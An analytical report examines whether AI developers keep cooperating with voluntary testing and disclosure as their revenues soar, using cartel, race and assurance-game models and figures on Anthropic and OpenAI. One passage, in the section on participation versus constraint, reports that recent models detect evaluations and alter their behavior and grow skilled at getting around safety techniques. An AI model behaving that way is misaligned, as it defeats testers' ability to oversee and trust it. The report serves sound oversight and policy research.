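# Whether AI developers keep cooperating with voluntary oversight as commercial stakes rise

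## What voluntary oversight consists of and how far the stakes have risen

Voluntary oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the testing, disclosure and safety commitments that companies accept without a legal duty. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 these companies have, largely by choice, given government testers access to unreleased models, published policies on dangerous capabilities and reported test results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and included the developers' voluntary commitments despite their weak design, reasoning that they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. The developers made most of these commitments when their businesses were small. By late 2026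 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of roughly $130 billion, and it is unclear how much of the earlier behavior will continue.

### The testers and the three instruments

Two government bodies test models by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the US institute, says the institute originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and that its job is to develop tests and guidelines. Unlike a drug regulator, neither body can keep a product off the market.

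Companies have agreed to three forms of voluntary oversight. The first is pre-release access, in which an outside tester examines a model before customers can use it. The second is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, a framework might say that a model able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon may be sold only with filters that block such requests. The third is public disclosure, mainly through the system card (or model card), which is published with a model and reports that model's capabilities, risks and test results. Nobody can apply a framework without test results, and readers outside the company usually learn of those results from the system card.

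Most voluntary oversight of AI developers took shape in about a year. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first pledge listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) is security testing before release. That September Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Sixteen firms then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and the British government published the commitments on 21 May 2024. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI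 giving it access to major new models. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* as not legally binding.

### The conditions of 2023 and 2024

The oversight arrangements formed when developers were willing to cooperate, access was voluntary, and competitive pressure was modest. Any lesson from that period about what works in AI oversight depends to some degree on all three conditions.

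Developers' willingness to cooperate was patchy even then. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had promised access at Bletchley had yet to provide it. The early period is therefore a poor baseline for full cooperation, and some of the gaps that appeared later may date from that period.

It has also become less clear that access is voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering executive action on clearing new models before release. A company that signs under those conditions may be willing, or may be trying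 to avoid stricter government action. But competitive pressure is the condition that has changed most, and it is the easiest to quantify.

### Revenue, valuation and rivals

AI companies usually state their revenue as an annualized run rate, which extends a recent period's income to twelve months. OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's figures for 2023 to 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). OpenAI's November 2026 figure comes from anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes. Anthropic gave its 2023 figure to investors, according to *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Its figures for early 2025 and May 2026 come from company statements collected in AllMind's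 *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and its latest comes from a securities filing examined in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Annualized revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion (September) |
| 2024 | $6 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion | nearly $10 billion (forecast for year-end) |
| May 2026 | – | more than $47 billion |
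| Autumn 2026 | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (31 October) |

The forecast for the end of 2025 is from Fortune (2025).

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees over 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, so one strong month lifts the total quickly. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026), an outside estimate by a data firm, put OpenAI at $56 billion in late November, about 12% above the reported figure. Revenue under standard accounting rules is a more reliable guide, and it still shows a very large change. Anthropic recorded $16.956 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about twelve times the $1.382 billion it recorded in the same quarter a year earlier.

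Swings between companies are better evidence of competitive pressure than size, since a monopolist can be very large and face little pressure. A developer's income now responds to the quality of its latest model within a month or two. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Within weeks the positions had reversed. Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% in October alone, by Ehsan's calculation, while OpenAI's stayed flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's internal target. The reported reasons included the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Google's Neon model, released in late November, was also taking market share.

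Developers also release models quickly. Anthropic launched its Fable and Mythos 5.1 models on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on the market by early December, less than three months after Astra. Version numbers are an imprecise measure of pace, because each company decides what counts as a major release. Still, if a company releases a new model about every three months, a month of outside testing before launch equals a third of the time between releases.

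Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. Amazon released its first, Ergo, in the first days of December 2026, and Forlini reports a good early reception. These models matter for oversight because a frontier developer can keep its own model off the market but cannot recall a comparable one that a rival has let people download.

Anthropic's valuation has grown roughly in step with its run rate, about eightfold in a year. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in December 2025. On 19 November 2026 it went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds at $81 billion, ahead of the previous record of about $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June. For the company's value at the first day's close, *Anthropic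 pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gives about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same share price of about $97. The difference probably comes from the share count, as the lower figure fits the shares already in issue and the higher one fits a count that also includes shares promised to employees and others.

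Anthropic now has outside shareholders to answer to, but it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the general voting power and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote out a cautious management. Spending commitments may put more pressure on the company than shareholders do. Leases and other deals oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, whether or not its models ship on time.

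### Four costs of compliance

The cost of compliance is what a company loses by cooperating. It has four parts, and they have not grown at the same rate.

Delay is the most visible cost of voluntary oversight. TickerTrends estimated that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate rose by about $6 billion in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If the model caused the whole rise, holding it back for four weeks would have cost OpenAI about $460 million, roughly three times the company's total revenue over four weeks at its 2023 rate. Part of the rise came before the launch, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. It could also be higher if customers who left for a rival during the delay stayed there.

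The harm from revealing secrets is harder to estimate in money. Someone testing an unreleased model learns what the model can do, and may learn something about how the company built it and what the company plans to sell. In 2023, a leak of this information would have interested a few competitors. Now it could help a rival plan its own launch and, if the company is listed, move its share price.

Providing staff time for oversight has probably become less of a burden relative to company size. Supporting outside testers takes engineers who know the model well, and Anthropic grew from about 500 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 by December 2025. A large firm can set up a permanent team for this work, while a small one had to interrupt its research. Still, few people can answer a tester's hardest questions, and the company also wants them working on the next model.

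Withholding products is potentially the largest cost. A delay postpones income, but a developer that decides not to sell a model, or to sell it only to approved customers, forgoes income for as long as the restriction lasts. By the same rough estimate, withholding GPT-6 Astra would forgo about $6 billion over a year. The record of 2023 and 2024 also provides the least evidence about whether developers will accept this cost, because a company with little revenue had little to lose by withholding a product.

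So a company might reasonably keep accepting some of these burdens while refusing others. Lending a model to a government laboratory for two weeks takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but acting on the laboratory's findings can mean losing a product.

### Taking part and being constrained

Judging cooperation under pressure means asking both whether companies still sign the agreements, hand over the models and publish the documents, and whether doing so still constrains what they do. A developer could give testers every model on schedule and then release each one on the day it had already chosen, whatever the testers found.

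A definition that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens helps to separate the two. Under this definition, accountability requires an overseer that can observe what the company does, and a competent body that can make the company justify itself and impose consequences. Taking part in voluntary oversight allows the observation, but a memorandum with no legal force carries no penalties, so any constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's own safety framework, its customers, or a government it does not want to annoy.

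Participation is fairly easy to count, and so far it has widened as revenue has grown. CAISI and its predecessor had announced testing agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026. That counts against the simplest prediction, that companies stop cooperating as soon as it becomes expensive. Whether oversight constrains companies is much harder to observe, because that requires knowing what they would otherwise have done. The evidence would be that a company rescheduled a launch, added a safeguard or held back a product because of a finding, but companies seldom publish the plans they abandon.

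On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept evaluators embedded in its operations but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Mowshowitz concludes that the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Although that dispute was about how models are used rather than how they are tested, it shows the company accepting a commercial loss to keep a limit in place.

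Voluntary oversight could also constrain companies less even if they keep their promises. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, as Rost notes, and full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve this problem. Anthropic has similarly warned prospective investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result" of the models' growing skill at getting around safety techniques. If that happens, testers could keep their current access and still find less that would give a company reason to change its plans.

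## Why a company cooperates, and what changes when cooperation costs more

A developer that agrees to a request for pre-release access bears the cost of compliance, but one that refuses may lose the trust of customers and officials, bring on a stricter law, or prompt its rivals to refuse as well. Economists and political scientists have modeled all of these losses, though mostly for cartels, treaties and technology races. In most of the models, cooperation can survive higher revenue as long as the losses from refusing grow as fast as the gains.

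### A single decision

Suppose a new model would add 10% to a company's revenue, and outside testing delays the launch by 30 days. The delay costs the company 10% of 30 days' revenue, or about 0.82% of its annual revenue. Suppose also that refusing the test would do $200 million of damage to its reputation. The table compares a company with $1 billion of annual revenue and one with $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's level in late November 2026.

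| Illustrative figures | $1 billion company | $50 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $8 million | $411 million |
| Fixed reputational loss from refusing | $200 million | $200 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover for refusing | $30 million | $1.5 billion |

The smaller company agrees to the test to protect its reputation. The larger one refuses and is $211 million better off for it. Refusing becomes the better choice financially at about $24 billion of annual revenue, a level OpenAI probably passed during 2026. A fine set as a share of revenue deters both companies because it grows with the income at stake, but a 3% fine stops working once the company puts its chance of being fined below about 27%.

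Some of these assumptions overstate the cost of the delay. The figures are revenue, and AI models cost a lot to run, so the lost profit would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the income from those 30 days is lost. If a model sells for the same number of months whenever it launches, a delay only postpones that income. The income is lost if a rival's next release ends the model's best months on a date the company can't control, which is closer to how the market worked in late 2026.

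The assumption that the reputational loss is fixed matters more than either of these. A company with fifty times the revenue has more customers to disappoint, and if the damage were 1% of revenue instead of a flat $200 million, both companies would agree to the test. But there are reasons to doubt that the damage grows in proportion to revenue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that buyers find it hard to learn how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot easily pay less for a riskier one. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product. And commentators attribute the swings in market share during 2026 mainly to model quality, which gives little reason to expect customers to leave over a skipped test.

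### When the company expects to be asked again

Testing agreements cover a series of models, so a refusal today can affect how others treat the company later. Game theorists analyze this as a repeated game. In this model, a company that refuses gains g once and loses L in every later period as a result. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. The later losses are therefore worth δL + δ²L + δ³L + … today, which equals L × δ/(1 − δ). The company keeps cooperating as long as g is no larger than that sum.

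If a company would gain 5 (g) by refusing oversight and then lose 1 (L) in each later period, its choice depends on its discount factor, δ. When δ is 0.9, the future losses are worth 9 today, which is more than the gain, so the company cooperates. When δ is 0.5, they are worth only 1, so it refuses. The threshold is a δ of about 0.83. If revenue growth multiplied g and L by the same factor, the threshold would not change.

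A company's δ is lower if it is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. Consider a patient company, with a pure discount factor of 0.98 per period, whose managers see a 20% chance each period that the relationship ends because one developer pulls decisively ahead or a government takes over the matter. Its effective δ is 0.98 × 0.8, or 0.784. The future losses are then worth about 3.6, and the company refuses. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI advances quickly enough, responsible development becomes more like a one-shot game. So two developers with equal revenue could reasonably respond differently to the same request if one expects the decisive stage within two years and the other expects decades of ordinary competition.

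Somebody also has to impose the loss in each period, and the threat works only if they would want to carry it out. A testing institute such as AISI or CAISI has a reason not to, because cutting off a developer for refusing one test would mean losing the chance to test its next model, which may be the one the institute most needs to see. A developer that understands this will expect L to be small. Governments can penalize a company in other ways, such as withholding contracts, but a testing institute does not control those.

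### Current stakes and expected growth

The best-known argument that cooperation is harder to sustain when business is good comes from the study of cartels. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models companies that keep prices high without a written agreement because cheating would bring back full competition. Their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, gives the derivation. Every company sees the period's demand before it sets a price. A company that cheats can slightly undercut the others and take the whole market, so with N equal companies it gains N − 1 times its normal profit. That gain is larger in a boom, but the punishment stays the same size because it consists of lost future profits, and the model treats demand in each period as independent of demand in the last. Above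 some level of demand, a company therefore gains more from cheating than it loses from the punishment.

In the model, the companies respond to a boom by making their agreement less demanding. They settle for somewhat lower prices, which makes cheating less profitable and preserves the agreement. Cooperation collapses under high demand only in a simpler version, where companies must choose between full cooperation and none. If AI oversight works in a similar way, rising stakes would first weaken what developers agree to. They would keep signing agreements but give testers less time or promise less in their safety frameworks, so counting signatures would not reveal the change.

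With steady demand, full cooperation requires that the number of companies, N, be no larger than 1/(1 − δ). That limit is ten companies when δ is 0.9 and two when δ is 0.5.

The assumption that a good period reveals nothing about the next one fits AI poorly, because AI revenue has grown for years and developers plan on more growth. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let companies' expectations move with the business cycle. In their model, the immediate gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but cooperation is hardest to sustain in recessions, when a breakdown would destroy relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, companies can sustain cooperation more easily when demand is rising than when it is falling.

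With the earlier numbers (a gain of 5, a loss of 1 and δ of 0.9), if the per-period loss grows by 5% each period along with the business, the future losses are worth about 17 instead of 9. If the business is expected to shrink by 10% each period, they are worth about 4.3, less than the gain, and cooperation fails although nothing about the current period has changed.

By Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning, the developer under the most pressure to stop cooperating is the one with the most to gain today. Haltiwanger and Harrington's reasoning points instead to a developer whose growth has stalled, as OpenAI's did for two months in the autumn of 2026.

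The argument from growth also has limits. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, a later extension of the model, reverses the prediction when companies' capacity is small enough. If companies can sell all they can produce in a boom, a breakdown of cooperation costs them little, because they earn well even when fully competing. This exception could apply to AI developers, because they have to secure scarce computing power well in advance. More fundamentally, expected growth supports cooperation only if a company thinks its future income depends on continuing to cooperate. If its managers believe future income will go to whoever has the best model, regardless of its testing record, then growth raises g but not L.

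### Races between developers

Unlike a cartel member, who worries about losing profits, a developer in a race worries about finishing second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from these races within five years at 16.6%. These are opinions about the size of the problem, and formal models of races are more useful for working out when it arises.

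*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another team. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

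When no team knows anyone's capability, each team cuts safety (s) until the gain from a further small cut equals the loss. The cut raises the team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But with n teams, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

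In this model, rising commercial stakes mainly increase enmity, because losing matters more to a company when more depends on coming first. But the model is an extreme case, in which the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no regulator or customer acts during it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race, in which developers take many steps, earn a small benefit at each one, and compete for a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves faster by a factor s, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The simulated developers copy strategies that have done well instead of calculating an optimal plan. When the race is short, mutual safety is better for everyone if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe conduct spreads by imitation only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With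 a speed gain of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The researchers call the range between them a dilemma zone, where unsafe conduct prevails even though safety is better for the group.

The zone is wide even when cutting corners gains very little. With a speed advantage of just 10%, the zone runs from 0.09 to 0.70 under the same formulas. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation below the zone would do harm by slowing useful progress. That conclusion depends on counting only the developers' own payoffs. If a setback also hurts the public, safety becomes worthwhile for everybody at a lower value.

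In a long race, however, income along the way matters more than the final prize, so safe strategies do well if unsafe conduct is risky enough or likely enough to be detected. Higher revenue could therefore make a developer more careful by giving it a steady business to protect. Anthropic's valuation does not show which case investors expect. The company was worth about 19 times its annualized revenue when it went public, which could reflect either decades of expected sales or a bet on one very large prize.

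People placed in such a race behave roughly as these models assume. In an experiment designed by Domingos and Han, two players repeatedly choose between a safe and an unsafe action. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, the unsafe action advances a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and always earns 1.4 points more in that round. Its only downside is a private risk that accumulates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe action more often. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about how companies make decisions. Still, the lead among frontier developers changed hands within weeks in the autumn of 2026, and if being behind causes unsafe choices, each developer will at times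 be under the most pressure to make them.

More recent models include the possibility that everyone loses the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk racing is no longer one.

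In their formulas, the more profitable each advance is, the more dangerous AI has to look before profit-seeking companies would prefer to slow down together. Suppose both companies' profits grow at rate k when they advance together at full speed, and safety research moves at a fraction v of that speed. Racing together is worth less than pacing together once the effective rate of disaster exceeds (1 − v) × k. If v is 0.5 and k is 10% a year, the threshold is a 5% annual hazard. Doubling k doubles the threshold.

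Race models give different answers about whether disclosure makes a race safer. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and about 67% when everybody does, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its safety margin. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until launch, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because nobody in the 2013 model can respond after the race, whereas a company in the 2026 model can see its rival speed up and do the same. Frontier developers do respond to each other's releases, so the 2026 result is probably the better guide to ordinary competition. The older result might matter more near a decisive breakthrough.

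*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when they race, and would last 69 months under a common limit on the computing power each may devote to research. Most of the inputs are illustrative, and Gan assumed the 18-month pace and then calculated how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce it. The model therefore cannot show that companies do race this hard, but it does show that, on these inputs, impatience and disregard for other people's losses would not be enough to explain such a pace. A company with only those two motives would accept a month's delay even if the delay reduced the danger by only a tenth as much as it does in the model.

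Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from going faster. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, though perhaps not by much. In the model, making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if developers coordinate their pace. A single developer that slows down also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly follow.

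### Cooperation that depends on rivals

If one company's restraint achieves little, each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, treat responsible development as this kind of problem. They distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a company does better by defecting whatever its rival does, from the Stag Hunt, also known as the assurance game. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

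How much a company must trust its rival before cooperating depends on four payoffs. Suppose a developer gets 4 if both companies cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is then the better bet if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above two-thirds. If market growth raises the payoff for defecting against a cooperative rival to 3.8, the required probability rises to 91%. If that payoff reaches 5, no amount of trust is enough, and the assurance game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying all four payoffs by fifty would leave the required probability unchanged, so market growth makes cooperation harder only if it raises the reward for defecting against a cooperative rival faster than the reward for mutual cooperation.

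Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, large gains from mutual cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from exploiting others, and large losses if everybody defects. Close competition tends to work against several of these at once. The researchers assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledge that this may be wrong, because late entrants in many markets learn from the leader's mistakes and overtake it. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, but in practice a rival may be unable to tell whether a shorter testing period is a breach or a scheduling problem.

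In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements matter in an assurance game, because each one raises the others' confidence, but they don't matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus the position that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. That position fits an assurance game, but it would equally suit a company that wanted to sound cooperative and did not expect such an arrangement. Giving companies a way to verify that their rivals have accepted limits would help tell the two cases apart. A company in an assurance game should then accept limits too, while a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma will find another objection.

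Trust can also break down. Rost notes that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. One remedy is to penalize developers that break their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the race model of Han and colleagues by letting developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions from peers or an institution for those who break it. This produced good outcomes in every short-race scenario the researchers considered. That result depends on the sanctions, which the pledges of 2023 and 2024 lacked.

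### Cooperating to hold off a law

A company may also cooperate because it expects something worse if it does not. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models industries that restrain themselves to keep the public from demanding regulation. The argument depends on political action being costly. Suppose a strict law would be worth 14 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 10, so people will campaign. If the industry volunteers measures worth 5, the law would add only 9, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The industry gains as long as the voluntary measures cost it less than the law would have.

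Maxwell and colleagues found support for the argument in data showing that companies released less toxic chemical waste where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, increased. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a set of experiments in the *American Political Science Review*, tested the other half of the argument, that voluntary programs reduce the demand for law. Fairly modest environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

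Unlike a fixed reputational loss, this motive grows with revenue. For the company that earns $50 billion and gains 10% from a new model, a law that delayed each launch by 30 days would cost $411 million per launch, while a voluntary two-week test would cost $192 million. If the test prevents the law, the company saves about $219 million per launch. At $1 billion of revenue, it would save about $4 million. So a developer could participate more as its income rises, even if it cares only about income. That would fit the new testing agreements of May 2026, which came as the US administration was reportedly considering stricter action.

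The wish to avoid legislation motivates companies to cooperate only if the threat of a law is credible and the voluntary measures are visible enough to weaken it. Companies also have to stop each other from free-riding, since all of them escape the law if enough of them cooperate. That is easier with half a dozen frontier developers than with thousands of chemical plants. The motive disappears if officials stop threatening to legislate or if they pass the law. While it lasts, it supports only enough cooperation to satisfy the public, which may be much less than a safety engineer would want.

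### What past compliance reveals

Reputation, patience, trust in rivals and fear of regulation can all lead a company to behave the same way while cooperation requires little of it, so the record of 2023 and 2024 is hard to interpret. Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Scholars of what became known as the managerial school had observed that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed with that observation but not with the conclusion that cooperation needs little enforcement.

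Downs and colleagues compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. If an orchestra rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, an official might decide that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they would be tempted to break. Downs and colleagues therefore consider a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, so compliance with it is little evidence that states will keep a treaty that requires cuts.

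In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100% consider cutting them, with δ at 0.95. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. Two periods of punishment for cheating are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. Perfect compliance with the 5% treaty would not reveal that limit.

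The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes reply for the managerial school that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they do so because the terms are ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or conditions have changed. Punishment then does little good and may set off a series of retaliations more damaging than the original breach. Clearer terms, technical help and openness work better, and openness also deters deliberate cheats because they expect to be caught. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined, but they object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand.

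Both explanations could apply to AI developers. A company that gives a tester late or partial access may be protecting its launch date, or it may be short of engineers to support the test. If lapses occur mostly where terms are vague and staff are short, that would suggest the managerial school is right and better drafting will help. If they occur mostly around the most valuable launches, at companies with plenty of staff and clear obligations, that would support Downs and colleagues.

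Probability theory can be used to estimate how much one act of compliance should count as evidence of a developer's commitment. Suppose a committed developer cooperates even when doing so substantially harms its interests, while an opportunist cooperates only when it benefits. An observer starts with even odds that a developer is either type. When a request demands little, such as publishing a system card, the committed developer complies 95% of the time and the opportunist 90%. Each act of compliance therefore multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After ten such acts, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, and the probability that the developer is committed has risen from 50% to only about 63%.

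Suppose a developer faces a single expensive request, such as postponing a major launch because of a tester's findings, and that the committed developer complies 90% of the time and the opportunist 20%. Complying once multiplies the odds that the developer is committed by 4.5, raising the probability from 50% to about 82%. About 28 cheap acts would have the same effect. A refusal is even more informative. If the developer with ten cheap acts behind it refuses the expensive request, the probability that it is committed falls from 63% to about 18%.

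Real evidence is usually weaker than these figures suggest. The ten cheap acts count separately only if they are independent, and a developer that publishes ten system cards under the same political pressure has in effect passed one test. An expensive act is informative only if an opportunist would have refused. If it would have complied 60% of the time, perhaps to head off a law or impress customers, the probability rises only to 60%. The same caution applies to Anthropic's dispute with the US government over surveillance, which was costly but may also have pleased some customers and staff. Even a committed developer may have a limit, and one that gives up $400 million by delaying a launch has not shown that it would give up several billion by withholding a model.

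Some of what people learned when companies had little to lose by cooperating does not depend on goodwill. A method for measuring whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon works the same way whether the developer submits the model willingly or under a court order. Staff who have learned to run such tests keep their skills, and institutes still know how to store an unreleased model securely and how long a proper evaluation takes. Results from earlier models remain useful as a baseline. But testers can use a method only if they get what it requires. If relations break down, they can still run a test that needs only what a paying customer can reach, but they need the developer's help if the test requires a version of the model without its safeguards or an engineer at the company to explain an odd result. Estimates of how quickly companies grant access, how candidly they answer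 questions and how often they act on findings do depend on goodwill, and are the least likely to remain accurate.

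## Pre-release access for government testers

An agreement on pre-release access leaves most practical questions open, including how many days the testers get and which version of the model they test. The developer and the testers settle these for each launch, usually in private, so the number of signed agreements gives only a rough idea of how much testing takes place.

### From signature to launch

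In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. It did not say which models counted as major or how long before release it would get access.

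CAISI had renegotiated these agreements by 5 May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the changes reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and are partly meant to give the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI. NIST did not include the terms in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers now get more or less time. Less time would be the kind of weakening that Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

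Once an agreement is in place, the developer has to give testers a particular version of the model. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an early version, called a checkpoint, gives testers more time but may behave differently from the model that goes on sale. If testers wait for the final version, they may have only days. The company has more control over the schedule because it knows better than anyone outside when the model will be ready.

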